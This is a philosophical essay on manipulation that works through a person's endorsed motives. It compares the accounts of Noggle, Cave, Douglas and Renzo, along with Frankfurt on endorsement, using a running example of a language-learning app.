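# Manipulation through motivations a person endorses: self-guidance accounts of influence

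## Self-guidance, endorsed motivations and the question they raise about manipulation

Manipulation is a way of getting people to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. Philosophers usually place it between rational persuasion and coercion. In rational persuasion, one person offers another reasons or evidence and leaves her to weigh them. In coercion, one person uses force, or makes the consequences of refusing so severe that no one could reasonably be expected to refuse.

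On most accounts, manipulation damages a person's ability to direct her own conduct. The manipulator gives her false beliefs, wears her down, or influences her without her noticing. But some influence leaves her judgement intact and makes use of it. She acts on a motive that she has and is glad to have, while somebody else decides what end it will serve. Whether this is also manipulation is harder to say, because the answer depends on what it means for a person to direct herself and on how much her approval of a motive matters.

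### Between persuasion and coercion

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle imagines that Tonya plans to do Y and Irving wants her to do X. Irving has tried giving Tonya reasons, without success, and he is unwilling to use force. He might instead exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she does Y. Noggle lists ten such tactics, each of which people could reasonably call manipulation, and they work in quite different ways. Exaggeration gives Tonya a false picture of her options. The threat to sulk makes Y less attractive to her, though her picture of her options may be accurate.

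If Y is seriously immoral, guilt may be what Tonya ought to feel, in which case Irving is perhaps not manipulating her.

The border between manipulation and coercion is no sharper. Noggle takes a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, whose 1986 book on informed consent contains one of the earliest sustained philosophical discussions of manipulation. A doctor makes clear that she will be upset if her patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is his best option, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden and her co-authors count this as manipulation because the doctor applies more pressure than a persuader and less than a coercer.

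Defining manipulation as everything in that middle ground would count a good deal of innocent behaviour as manipulation. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview gives the interviewer almost no rational basis for judging what he is like on other days, yet hardly anyone would say that he manipulates her. The same goes for a health agency that prints graphic pictures of diseased lungs for smokers who already know the risks.

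Noggle's entry separates two questions that are easily confused in this sort of case. The "identification question" is which influences are manipulative, and the "evaluation question" is when manipulation is wrong, and why. Anyone who defines manipulation as all influence other than persuasion and coercion, and who also thinks manipulation is always wrong, has to condemn the job candidate's suit, which is absurd. Identifying an influence as manipulative also doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an interrogator, plays on her guilt until she tells him where it is. He has manipulated her, but most people would think him justified. Many philosophers therefore treat manipulation as wrong *pro tanto*, which means that there is always some moral reason against it, but other considerations can outweigh that reason. Conduct can also be wrong without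 being manipulative, as when a company overcharges its customers or sells them something shoddy without manipulating anyone.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and some doubt that one exists. The abstract of *Defining Manipulation* (2025) acknowledges this, then offers a working account on which a manipulator fails to respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Much depends on what "respect" means here. A person can fail to respect a capacity by damaging it, as a liar does, and arguably also by leaving it intact but treating it as a tool.

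### What self-guidance is

Self-guidance means directing one's actions by one's own reasons and values. Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, uses the word for action that an agent guides in light of her practical point of view, which is roughly her own take on the matter. On this account, if someone has several conflicting takes on a question and none is more hers than the rest, she has no point of view to guide her. Self-guidance therefore requires a fairly unified agent. People achieve that unity by reasoning well, which involves bringing their beliefs and intentions into some consistent order.

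Reasoning well requires sensible rules and some flexibility in applying them. In one of Parmer's examples, a woman intends to make peanut brittle at the weekend and sees that she will have to buy peanuts, which is ordinary reasoning from an end to the necessary means. Then she realizes that her mother, who is visiting, has a severe peanut allergy, and she drops the plan. Someone who kept following the rule and bought the peanuts anyway would still be reasoning, but badly, and to that extent she would be guiding herself less.

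None of this requires long deliberation. Parmer's main subject is nudging, which means steering people's choices through the design of the situation, without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. An employer might put bowls of fruit at the entrance to the staff cafeteria and hide the cookies under the cutlery. An employee who takes an apple because it is the first thing she sees that is good enough has ignored most of the options, but she has still judged the apple by what matters to her, and she could have walked on. If she grabs whatever comes first, her own point of view matters much less to the choice. Parmer leaves open the empirical question of which of these habits nudges rely on.

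Parmer concludes that people can reason well under a nudge, and that this creates a different worry: designers can rely on them to guide themselves toward the designers' own ends. On this view, the designer exploits one aspect of autonomy, self-guidance, and undermines autonomy in other respects.

Other writers use different terms for similar ideas. Noggle writes mostly of autonomy and rational deliberation. Massimo Renzo, who holds that manipulators exploit their targets' agency for their own ends, uses the term "practical agency". Hadisi (2024), in *Autonomy as Practical Understanding*, describes personal autonomy as complete self-government. Others, including John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, write of responsiveness to reasons, the ability to notice what counts for or against an action and to act accordingly. "Self-guidance" is a convenient name for what concerns all of them, but no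 established school goes by that name, and the terms are not synonyms. Parmer treats self-guidance as only one part of autonomy, so a person might guide herself perfectly well and still lack autonomy in some other way. A writer who uses "autonomy" to mean the whole of self-government could not describe her that way.

Self-guidance also comes in degrees. Someone who acts against her own considered judgement is, in Hadisi's terms, only partly self-governing, but the act is still hers and other people may fairly blame her for it. The target of manipulation nearly always acts for some reason of her own, so the fact that she chose to act does not rule out manipulation.

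### What it is to endorse a motive

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of endorsement in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson 1982). Frankfurt starts from the observation that people want things and also have wants about their wants. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she did not want it. Frankfurt calls her desire for the cigarette a first-order desire and her wish not to have that desire a second-order desire.

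Frankfurt then narrows the idea. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug because he thinks that knowing what it is like would help him treat them better. But he does not want to act on the craving, and may even lock the drug away in case it comes. In the more important kind of case, a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. Frankfurt calls this want a second-order volition. An endorsed motivation is therefore a motive that a person has and, on reflection, wants to be moved by. The doctor's craving would not qualify even if he acquired it, because he does not want it to move him to act.

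Frankfurt uses three addicts to show what the distinction is for. All have the same physical addiction, and none can resist it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it but always loses, so he can sensibly say that he is moved to take the drug against his will. The "wanton", as Frankfurt calls him, never asks himself which of his desires he wants to win. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would take steps to revive his craving if it began to fade. In Frankfurt's view, the willing addict takes the drug freely and of his own free will, even though his will is not free, since the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. He has made the craving his own because it also moves him because he wants it to.

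Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that neither addict controls what he does, but only the willing addict expresses himself in doing it. The two cases therefore distinguish theories that tie moral responsibility to control from theories that tie it to self-expression. They also distinguish endorsement from self-guidance. The willing addict endorses his motive, but his endorsement does not affect what he does, because he would have taken the drug anyway. By contrast, a person who guides herself by an endorsed motive would act differently if she came to think the motive was bad.

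In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that someone else deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He thinks both people may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who each flick a switch for the same lamp, neither aware of the other, are each fully responsible for the light. Frankfurt's point is about responsibility, and he does not ask whether the other person manipulated the addict. But it does suggest that even when a person wholeheartedly approves of his motive, someone else can also be responsible for what he does because of it.

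Two complaints about this picture are worth having in view. Hadisi, agreeing with the philosopher David Velleman, finds the addicts too dramatic for something so common. A man envies a colleague whom he also values as a friend, asks her an uncharitable question after her talk, and is ashamed of himself a moment later. That is motivation without endorsement, and no drug comes into it. (Frankfurt would not disagree that endorsement is an everyday matter. He allows that some people are moved by kindness when they want to be kind, with no forethought or struggle.)

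The other, deeper complaint is Watson's, made in his introduction to the 1982 collection and in his own essay there. He argues that a second-order desire is simply one more desire, and that Frankfurt has not explained why it should have any special authority to represent the person. Watson appeals instead to what a person values, as opposed to what she merely wants. In many cases the dispute makes no difference, because the person both wants to be moved by a motive and judges its object worth pursuing, as in the example that follows.

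### Ana and her Spanish app

Ana wants to learn Spanish, and she is glad that she wants to. She uses a free app that shows advertisements between exercises. The company that runs the app could deal with her in several ways:

- (a) It lies to her about her progress.
- (b) It sends her alerts that make her feel guilty, and she answers them by compulsion.
- (c) It uses her real wish to learn to keep her on exercises that earn more advertising money but teach less.
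- (d) It uses her real wish to learn to keep her on exercises that earn more advertising money and teach just as well.
- (e) It sends her the reminders that she asked for.

Case (a) resembles Irving's exaggerations. Ana plans her studying around what she takes to be her level, and the company has corrupted the information she plans with. In (b) she resembles the unwilling addict on a small scale, because she opens the app out of guilt that she would rather not act on. She may learn some Spanish, but she did not open the app because she wanted to learn. Both cases are examples of undermining influence, which makes a person direct herself less well or bypasses her self-direction altogether. Case (e) is the opposite. Ana knows that she will be tired by evening and will prefer to watch television, so she has recruited the company to strengthen the desire she wants to act on.

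Cases (c) and (d) are hard to classify this way. Ana's motive is her own, and it passes both Frankfurt's test and Watson's. She seems to pass Parmer's too, because she reasons sensibly from her aim to a means and would delete the app if she decided it was useless. The company depends on this self-guidance. The keener Ana is, the more exercises she does and the more advertisements she sees, so the company benefits from her resolve and has no reason to weaken it. Influence that works through a person's self-guidance and turns the results toward an end the influencer has chosen can be called harnessing influence.

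A sceptic might reply that (c) is just a version of (a), because Ana assumes that the company picks exercises for their teaching value and the company is content to let her. In many real cases that would be true, and the fault would then lie in what the company hides. But suppose a help page explains how advertising affects the choice of exercises, and Ana has read it and carried on. If (c) still seems objectionable, the objection cannot be only to concealment.

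The poor teaching doesn't obviously account for the whole problem either. A dull textbook also teaches less than a good one, and nobody accuses its publisher of manipulation. It is also risky to infer manipulation from poor results. Two economists, George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, described a range of sales practices as manipulative. Noggle reports Sarah Skwire's objection that they were too quick to see manipulation wherever people made choices the economists thought irrational. Ana may know that the exercises are easy and like them that way. Her slow progress would then be her own affair, whatever a more ambitious student would have done.

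Case (d) removes only the poor teaching. Ana learns as much as she would have from any other set of exercises, and she has no reason to regret the outcome. The company still chooses her exercises each evening by how much they earn it, and still relies on her enthusiasm to get her to do them. If that is unobjectionable, the complaint about (c) may just be that the lessons were bad, and it matters much less who decides what her motive is used for. Anyone who calls (d) manipulation has to accept that a person can be manipulated without any loss, through a desire she is glad to have. They would also need to explain why a piano teacher who makes a living from her pupils' love of music isn't manipulating them. Perhaps the difference is that the teacher does not choose pieces by how much each one earns her.

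## Influence that undermines a person's self-guidance

Hardly anyone would defend the company in case (a), where it lies to Ana about her progress, or in case (b), where its alerts make her feel so guilty that she opens the app compulsively. But philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. Some blame the kind of motive the influencer plays on, and others blame secrecy, a mental process that takes no account of reasons, or a mistake that the influencer induces. Whether the company also manipulates Ana in (c) and (d), where her judgement seems unimpaired, depends on which explanation we accept.

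### Motives outside a person's concerns

The philosopher Eric Cave gives an example of what he calls motive manipulation. A man has grudgingly agreed to see a play with a companion who he knows has a compulsive tendency, usually suppressed, to check the stove. Halfway to the theatre he triggers the compulsion, and they miss the opening. Without using force, threats or fraud, he has mobilized a motive that lies outside her concerns, and so got her to do something that her own ranking of those concerns would not have led her to do.

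The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains Cave's term "concern" as a conscious pro-attitude, which is roughly something a person knows she is in favour of. The man has to do very little, perhaps only mention the kitchen in passing, and what he says need not be false. The compulsion may then overpower her, so that she turns back while still thinking that the play matters more. Or it may change her priorities, so that by the time she turns back she thinks the stove matters more, though she would not have thought so when they set out.

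Cave bases his complaint on a principle he calls Modest Autonomy, under which people should not threaten one another's capacity to manage their concerns. Managing concerns includes adding, dropping and reordering them, and striving to realize them. The principle protects this capacity but doesn't guarantee that people will realize their concerns. For example, someone who opens a hot dog stand across from a thriving one will cost the existing stand's owner money he cares about, but that owner can still decide what to care about and pursue it.

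In *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, Cave applies the same idea to motives in general. On Cave's account, an influencer bypasses someone's rationality by changing their motives in a way that prevents them from changing those motives in response to apparent reasons. Cave's model case is a scene from Neil Strauss's book about pickup artists. A man gets a waitress to recall past feelings of attraction, then uses gestures and touches to attach those feelings to himself, without giving her any reason, good or bad, to want him.

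Cave keeps this definition narrow so that it excludes ordinary courtship, in which people hide their faults and feign interest in dull stories, and most of what parents and teachers do. On his definition, even a lie doesn't bypass rationality, because a person who changes her mind because of a falsehood still does so for an apparent reason.

Cave admits that the principle is so narrow that it misses some influence that seems wrong. In one case, Pat desires Sam but has resolved to abstain from sex with Sam for a month to get some perspective on the relationship. One evening Sam charms Pat until Pat's desire overwhelms the resolution. Cave thinks there is something wrong with this, but the principle does not forbid getting people to act on one of their existing motives instead of another, and Sam has only amplified a desire that Pat already had.

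Ana's case (a) therefore falls outside motive manipulation, since the company lies to her. The company may still be manipulating her, because Cave never claimed that all manipulation works on unconscious motives. If it did, none of the ten tactics that Irving might try on Tonya would qualify, as the encyclopedia entry points out. Whether case (b) is motive manipulation depends on what the alerts trigger in Ana. If she has a compulsion about unfinished tasks that she has never acknowledged, the red badge on the app's icon works on her as the thought of the stove works on the theatregoer. But if she feels guilty and knows it, she is more like Pat, and the company has only intensified the guilt she already felt.

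### Influence that the target does not notice

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum trace the fault in manipulation to secrecy. "Manipulation is hidden influence", they wrote in 2019, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The manipulator need not appeal to any unusual motive. Some evidence suggests, for instance, that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that it has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon who exploits this supplies accurate information, but the wording influences the patient's decision while she thinks only about the operation. If autonomy requires people to reflect critically on what moves them, they will usually fail to do so when they don't notice the influence.

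The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes some similar views. Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that the target of manipulation lacks knowledge or understanding of how someone is influencing her. In 2005, Alan Strudler offered a stricter test, but only as a sufficient condition. On his test, influence is manipulative if the manipulator's chain of events has its effect only because the target is unaware of it.

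Secrecy seems to be one way of manipulating people rather than what makes influence manipulative, since people also nag, sulk and lay guilt trips openly. A guilt trip is hard to miss, and noticing it doesn't always help. Defenders of secrecy can reply that the manipulator hides his intention. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield requires only that they be able to deny what they are doing. This reply fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while he destroys him, but it fits poorly with a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone, because they know she wants it.

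Case (b) shows the same gap in the hidden-influence account. Ana sees the alerts on her phone and knows that the company wants her to open the app. Under that account, this is not manipulation unless the company is hiding something else, such as having tested several wordings and kept the one that made users feel worst.

Even (a) needs some care, because Ana can see the progress report, and in one sense nothing about the influence is hidden. But she doesn't know that the report is false, so she doesn't understand how it is influencing her. This meets Ware's description, and probably Strudler's too, since the report would stop influencing her once she learned that the company had made it up.

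### Processes that take no account of reasons

In *Protecting Minds* (2026), the philosopher Thomas Douglas argues that people have a right against interference with their minds, comparable to the more familiar right against interference with their bodies. He does not set out to define manipulation. According to the summary in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the right protects people against actions that significantly alter their mental states through a process that is insensitive to the reasons bearing on that alteration. The book's abstract refers only to "some" actions of this kind, so the right may not cover all of them.

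Two cases from an earlier article, Douglas's *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024), help explain the second condition. One person comes to believe it will rain because somebody points out dark clouds on the horizon. Another comes to believe it because somebody electrically stimulates the relevant circuits in her brain. If the sky had been clear, pointing at it would not have produced the belief, but the stimulation would have worked just as well.

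Douglas thinks that purely psychological methods can infringe the right too. One of his examples is the loot box, a sealed package in a computer game that the player buys or earns without knowing what is in it. Douglas classes loot boxes as a form of conditioning. The game's designers supply rewards at unpredictable intervals, and the player develops an urge to open another box that does not depend on whether it is worth the money. She might know the exact odds and still feel the urge, so publishing them would satisfy a critic of secrecy without removing this problem.

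How the influencer produces an effect matters as much as how big the effect is. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) draw a comparison with bodily integrity. Someone who makes a listener retch by telling a disgusting story hasn't violated her bodily integrity, but he would have if he had made her retch by spiking her drink. Similarly, an argument may change a person's mind a great deal without infringing any of her rights.

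Douglas suggests in *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short piece about the book, that the size of an interference may depend on how important the altered mental state is. A state can be important because many others depend on it, as a belief in the scientific method supports much of a scientist's thinking. It can also be important because the person identifies with it, like an attachment to a friend who died long ago. Douglas is unsure whether knock-on effects count. If someone slips a mood-lifting drug into a gloomy man's coffee, and the man cheers up and develops a passion for model trains, it isn't clear whether the new passion makes the interference bigger.

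The boundary is difficult to draw, as examples in the 2024 article show. Someone applies a small electric current to the brain of his sleeping housemate Lucien, who has been gloomy and has refused to see a counsellor. Lucien's mood lifts for a week, with no other effects. Douglas takes this to be wrong even though it does Lucien good. He then imagines influencing Lucien's dreams with a buzzing sound, like that of a lamp that was on when Lucien recently got good news. This also seems like interference, although it works through a mental association rather than electrodes. But a rule broad enough to cover the buzzing might also cover a woman who makes herself more attractive by wearing perfume on a date. The article leaves that problem open. Under the conditions in the book, the answer would depend largely on whether her date's attraction to her is a *significant* alteration.

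Douglas's account explains what is wrong in (b) more clearly than the other accounts so far, provided that the alerts have conditioned Ana. She hears the sound and opens the app before asking herself whether she wants to study, and she would do the same if she were ill or already fluent. His account fits the lie in (a) less well. The lie works through Ana's ordinary habit of believing progress reports, and she would presumably give up the belief after one bad conversation with a Spanish speaker. In the article, Douglas puts deception in the grey area between clear interference and mere influence. This is consistent with his view, because he treats interference as a separate category that overlaps with manipulation, and a liar can wrong Ana without infringing this particular right.

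Not all interference with a person's mind is manipulation, either. A neuroscientist who secretly tinkers with someone's beliefs interferes with her mind, even if all the new beliefs are true and reasonable. Douglas observes that on some influential accounts of manipulation, such as Robert Noggle's, the neuroscientist has not manipulated her, because he has not made her mental states any worse.

### Induced mistakes

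In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares the manipulator to someone who operates a person's psychological levers, mainly belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. A person's beliefs should be true, and she should attend to those relevant to her situation. Her desires should match her beliefs about what she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to what matters. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals.

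Influence that undermines a person's self-guidance includes very different tricks. A swindler who poses as a police officer gives his victim a false belief. According to a well-known story, B. F. Skinner's students paid attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. They gave him a desire he had no reason to have. In a third case, Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack brings up her job to make her too anxious to resist his bullying. Everything he says about her job may be true, but it has nothing to do with the holidays, and he is counting on her anxiety to make it dominate her thinking.

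Noggle measures the ideal settings by what the *influencer* thinks is ideal for the person he influences. He models this on lying, since someone who asserts what he disbelieves has lied even if the statement happens to be true. On this account, a sincere influencer doesn't manipulate. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener will give their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves, is engaged in moral persuasion, even if the method is not strictly rational. A sincere racist who stirs up fear isn't manipulating anyone either, though Noggle adds that the racist may be doing something worse. Noggle kept his view when Gillian Brock suggested a counterexample, an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion but sincerely believes in the product.

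On this view, a critic of the company would have to know what its staff believed about Ana. The lie in (a) is easy to judge because they know her real level. In (b), they manipulate her if they think a missed lesson is nothing to feel guilty about but try to make her feel guilty anyway. They don't manipulate her if they sincerely believe she ought to feel terrible. If nobody at the company has considered the matter, it is hard to say that anyone is trying to lead her astray, but they might still be manipulating her on Michael Klenk's account, which allows that a manipulator may simply be careless.

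Pressure is a harder problem. In an example from Noggle (1996), a couple take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks, hoping that her sympathy will make his wishes seem more important than they are. If this works, Gretel's emotions mislead her. But she might give his wishes the weight they deserve and yield only because dinner with a sulking man is unpleasant. It is then hard to find a fault in her beliefs, desires or emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this objection against trickery accounts generally, citing nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail.

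Noggle's later version, the Mistake Account of 2025, explains pressure by weakness of will. Someone nags Gretel until she gives in, though she still thinks she ought to refuse. Acting against her own judgement is a kind of mistake, so nagging, like lying, works by leading a person into a mistake. The basis for this explanation was already in the 1996 paper, which counted temptation as manipulation because a tempter tries to make a person's strongest desire depart from what she believes she has most reason to do. Satan, for example, doesn't need to deceive the fasting Christ when he reminds him that he could turn stones into bread.

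Shlomo Cohen has doubted this last step, from pressure to weakness of will. His doubt is reasonable, because giving in can be sensible. The patient who took a drug to stay on good terms with his doctor may have judged correctly that, in the situation she had put him in, keeping her friendly was worth taking a pill he didn't much want. Noggle could reply that a patient who made no such mistake was bullied and not manipulated, but then he would have to say the same of much emotional blackmail, which most people regard as a textbook case of manipulation.

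The same difficulty arises in (b). Suppose Ana has decided to take the evening off but then opens the app against her better judgement. This is weakness of will, and the Mistake Account fits. Now suppose she instead works out, correctly, that two minutes of exercises will stop the alerts and give her a quiet evening. The company has sent her the same alert for the same purpose, and it seems odd that her good sense should change what the company is doing.

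### When the motive is Ana's own

In (c) and (d) the company relies on Ana's wish to learn Spanish, which is a very clear case of a concern in Cave's sense and nothing like the stove compulsion. Cave also considers cases where an influencer uses an unacknowledged motive to get someone to pursue her own concerns in a different way. The company would do this if it kept Ana on easy exercises by playing on an unconscious dread of breaking her run of daily lessons. Cave would call that manipulative and perhaps worrying, but not for the reason that motive manipulation is worrying, because it leaves her concerns intact. He says much the same about influence through a concern that is only tangential to the choice. If something is wrong with such influence, a principle other than Modest Autonomy has to explain what.

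In *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, Cave also describes manipulating a person more generally, as trying to control or change her artfully to serve one's own purposes. This description could plausibly cover both (c) and (d). But Cave thinks manipulation in this broad sense isn't objectionable as such, so fitting the description isn't enough to make either case objectionable.

Douglas's conditions don't cover these cases either. Ana wanted to learn Spanish before she installed the app, and she still uses it only because she thinks it teaches her. The case would be different if the company had built up her enthusiasm with randomized prizes. Because Ana identifies with her wish to learn, this would count as a larger alteration under Douglas's suggestion about importance.

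Concealment makes more of a difference. If the company hides how it chooses the exercises, and Ana could not easily find out, then on the hidden-influence account it manipulates her in (c). But it also manipulates her in (d), where she learns just as much, so the bad teaching makes no difference on this account. Strudler's stricter test does separate the two cases. In (c) Ana might well switch to another app if she understood how advertising affected her lessons, so the company may depend on her ignorance. In (d) she would probably not mind and would keep using the app. If Ana has read the help page, nothing relevant is hidden from her, and on either test the company does not manipulate her, however it uses her enthusiasm.

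A mistake about the exercises works similarly but has a wider reach. One case in Noggle's 1996 paper is a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes to overhead, including large salaries for its managers. The donors' motive is generous and presumably one they are glad to have. The charity still manipulates them, because it leaves out something relevant to their decision. Concealed (c) looks very similar, since the company knows that Ana is wrong about how it picks her exercises and prefers that she not think about it.

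In (d) Ana may hold the same false belief, but whether it is relevant depends on what she cares about. The advertising money is irrelevant to her decisions if she cares only about learning, but it becomes relevant if she also cares who profits from how she spends her evenings. In that case, a company that knew this and kept quiet would be trying to keep a relevant truth from her.

The help page corrects the mistake, but Noggle's account could still apply to the disclosed version of (c), because a person can attend to the wrong things as well as believe false ones. In a footnote, he describes two rivals at dinner with someone whose affection they both want. One is a chemist whose habit of ruminating aloud about his work annoys the person he hopes to impress. The other mentions a new finding in chemistry to get him talking about it. The chemist may be grateful for the news, and he is thinking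 about a subject he loves, but his rival has still manipulated him by drawing his attention away from what the rival takes to be the matter at hand.

The company could do this to Ana if it chose exercises absorbing enough to keep her from asking whether her Spanish was improving. She might have read the help page months ago but not have it in mind. That would be manipulation through a motive she endorses, and the company would be at fault for where it had steered her attention. In (d) the company would have no such reason to distract her. She could check her progress every evening, find it excellent, and go on doing the exercises that earn the company the most.

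## Influence that uses a person's self-guidance for someone else's ends

A manipulator usually needs the other person to think. The target has to notice apparent reasons for an action, decide on it and carry it out, and the manipulator's plan would fail if she did this badly. Massimo Renzo, a philosopher at King's College London, bases an account of manipulation on this dependence. Cave, Douglas and Noggle look mainly for what an influencer has damaged or bypassed. Renzo agrees that manipulation damages the target's capacity to guide herself, but he thinks the manipulator does this damage by using that same capacity.

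Renzo outlined the account in 2021 and developed it in two 2025 papers, "Why Manipulation Is Wrong" and "Manipulation and Practical Agency". In the second, Renzo also responds to Sophie Gibert's view that manipulation involves no distinctive wrong. Renzo uses "practical agency" to mean the capacity to work out what one has reason to do and to act accordingly.

### The target does the thinking

Getting a colleague drunk or hitting her on the head could stop her from acting on her reasons. Renzo (2021) points out in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* that neither would be manipulation, because both disable her judgement. When Tom Sawyer has to paint Aunt Polly's fence, he instead pretends to enjoy the work so much that his friends decide to spend their afternoon doing it for him.

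Renzo describes the trick using the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between a person's actual reasons and her apparent reasons, which are roughly the ones she would have if things were as they seem to her. Tom's friends have no good reason to give up a free afternoon to do someone else's chore. His feigned pleasure gives them an apparent reason to believe that painting is fun, and this belief gives them an apparent reason to paint. They reason sensibly from what they have seen, and by painting they achieve an end that Tom chose.

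Trying harder would not have helped the boys, since a boy determined to make the most of his afternoon would pick up a brush sooner than one who didn't bother to think about it. In Renzo's view, manipulation is so insidious because the more its victim tries to do what she has reason to do, the further she gets from doing it.

The manipulator must also intend the gap between apparent and actual reasons. If a maid had left Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's room by accident, Othello might have become just as jealous, but the maid would not have manipulated him.

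### Two ways of falling short

A manipulator can keep someone from doing what they have reason to do, or get them to do it for the wrong reason. Renzo illustrates both with an office that is considering a policy against discrimination, which an employee has good reason to support. A colleague might exploit the employee's insecurity to get him to oppose the policy. Or the colleague might persuade him to support it, but only because doing so will impress the boss.

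The second way is easy to overlook, because the employee ends up on the right side and may be pleased with himself. It also looks too broad. A charity that gives every donor a raffle ticket gets some people to donate for the prize, and it may well have planned on that, but it would be odd to call the raffle manipulation. Renzo has a partial answer, which is that an honest raffle uses neither deception nor psychological pressure. His definition of deceptive manipulation requires the influencer to use deception to interfere with the target's deliberation, and he allows that other kinds of manipulation work by other means, such as psychological pressure.

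But a colleague who truthfully reports the boss's opinion doesn't deceive anyone either. Perhaps the difference is that the charity adds a reason for giving and leaves the others as they were, while the colleague wants the employee to act only on the boss's approval and forget what the policy is for.

### Bianca and the bomb

Most of the 2021 paper concerns a much more violent case. Al dislikes Clint. Although he knows there is no bomb, Al gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set one off and kill many innocent people. Bianca can kill Clint without significant sacrifice, and she reasonably concludes that she has a duty to do it.

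Al has decided that Clint should die, and he needs Bianca to follow the evidence and to care enough about strangers to act on it. He could not have used someone stupid or callous in the same way. Bianca wants to protect innocent people, a motive hardly anyone would wish to be without. But her conscientiousness leads her to attack Clint, whom she has every reason not to kill.

Renzo varies the case to resist the claim that Al has taken over Bianca's agency and that her decision isn't really hers. In one variant, odd lighting creates an optical illusion that makes Clint look like a bomber. In another, Al sincerely believes in the bomb, has been careful with his evidence, and persuades Bianca in good faith. She sees equally convincing evidence in each case and reasons equally well from it. Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that manipulation does not take away the target's choice and so need not undermine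 her autonomy, and Renzo is willing to grant that Bianca exercises her agency as fully when Al tricks her as when the illusion misleads her.

What differs, he thinks, is that Al has wronged her. Al had a duty not to drive her apparent reasons away from her actual ones, and because he broke it he owes her protection from the consequences. If Clint can save himself by killing either Al or Bianca, he ought to kill Al. (If he can save himself only by killing Bianca, Al has no way to protect her, and she is liable just as she would be if the light had misled her.)

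Bianca is still responsible for how she acts on the reasons she seems to have. In another version of the case, she could shoot Clint but instead throws a grenade that will also badly injure a bystander. Al's lie doesn't excuse the grenade, because she wouldn't have needed it even if the lie had been true. Renzo can therefore hold Al responsible for manipulating Bianca without denying that she controls her own actions.

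### Using a person's agency as a means

In "Why Manipulation Is Wrong", Renzo connects this account with Kant's principle that we must never treat the humanity in a person merely as a means. The principle allows us to use people. A passenger may use a bus driver to get to work, for example, as long as he also treats her as someone with purposes of her own.

Some ways of using a person are more intimate than others. A man who hides behind a stranger to avoid an acquaintance uses her as a means, but he could have hidden behind a pillar instead. Al, by contrast, needs Bianca's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, which on Kant's view is central to a person's humanity. Renzo therefore calls manipulation a special form of using someone. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, he says that the manipulator co-opts the manipulated person's practical agency, which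 is then "turned against itself". The function of practical agency is to respond to reasons, but the manipulator uses it to bring about a failure to respond to them.

Critics often complain that Kantian accounts of manipulation allow only unemotional argument, since Kant seems to have had a very intellectual idea of rational agency. This complaint applies less to Renzo's account than to most, because he holds that people have reasons for emotions and desires as well as for beliefs. An appeal to someone's fear can therefore help her respond to her situation if there is something to be afraid of.

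His explanation has two parts. The first is that the target's agency serves the manipulator's ends, but the pupils' agency also serves the piano teacher's ends. The second is that the manipulator turns the target's agency against itself, which the teacher does not do. If manipulation is a distinctive wrong, the second part has to explain most of what makes it one.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Shlomo Cohen argues that no wrong-making feature, whether deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not even *pro tanto* wrong. He uses the word broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he counts it as manipulation to calm a nervous person's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more easily. Renzo could reply that if the person's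 insecurities are groundless, calming them helps her respond to her situation, so this is not manipulation. To that extent, they disagree more about what counts as manipulation than about how to treat a nervous person.

### When the end is the target's own

Paternalistic manipulation, which aims to benefit the person manipulated, is hard for this account to explain because the manipulator seems to have no ends of his own for that person to serve. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Irving wants what she decided on, and he uses a manipulative tactic to keep her away.

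Renzo answers that Irving does impose an end on her, namely that she achieve the goal she is pursuing. "I am still imposing my end on you", Renzo writes of such a case. Irving has made her happiness his own end, but he doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue her ends.

This point has some merit. Tonya had the right to decide to leave, and she has the right to reconsider, even unwisely. Her decision last month did not give Irving the authority to hold her to it.

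But imposing an end isn't unique to manipulation. Irving could impose the same end by hiding Tonya's car keys, without using her reasoning. He could also pursue that end by arguing with her honestly all night, and nobody would say that he had imposed it. Whether he imposes his end depends on how he influences her, so the answer still relies on the two ways of falling short.

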